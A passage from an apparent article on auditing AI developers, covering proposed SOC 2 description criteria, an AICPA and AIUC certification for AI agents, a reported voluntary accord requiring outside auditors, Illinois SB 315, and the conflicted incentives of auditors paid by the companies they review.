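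CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) covers a separate proposal from November on how a company describes its system in the report. For AI, this may matter as much as the new points of focus, because an auditor tests what the description includes. If the description mentions "cloud infrastructure" but not the retrieval index, the auditor won't test the index.

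The AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in offering a certification for AI systems and agents. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive independent review of these systems' business risks, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). It should fill some of the gaps in an ordinary SOC 2 report, but a reviewer still needs to ask how many items the auditor tested and from which populations. The certification also won't help against an auditor who signs whatever the client's software produces.

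### New demand for outside auditors

AI developers are about to need many more audits. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

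So the companies have to choose their auditors a month before anyone has to settle the standards. In the meantime an auditor can do useful work, such as listing the components, exporting the permissions and securing the logs. But an opinion issued that early could only cover whether a company follows its own rules, which it can change.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large developers of frontier AI to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

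Like Delve's clients, the most capable AI developers will then have a deadline, a need for a clean result and a choice of competing auditors. There is good reason to expect better audits of these developers, because they are few and prominent and a scandal would badly hurt an auditor. But the developer normally pays the auditor, and a firm that checks all 40 exports of model weights will charge more than one that checks ten.

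Developers that delete their access logs after a few months should stop before 2027 begins, because an auditor who arrives in early 2028 may want to test all of 2027.
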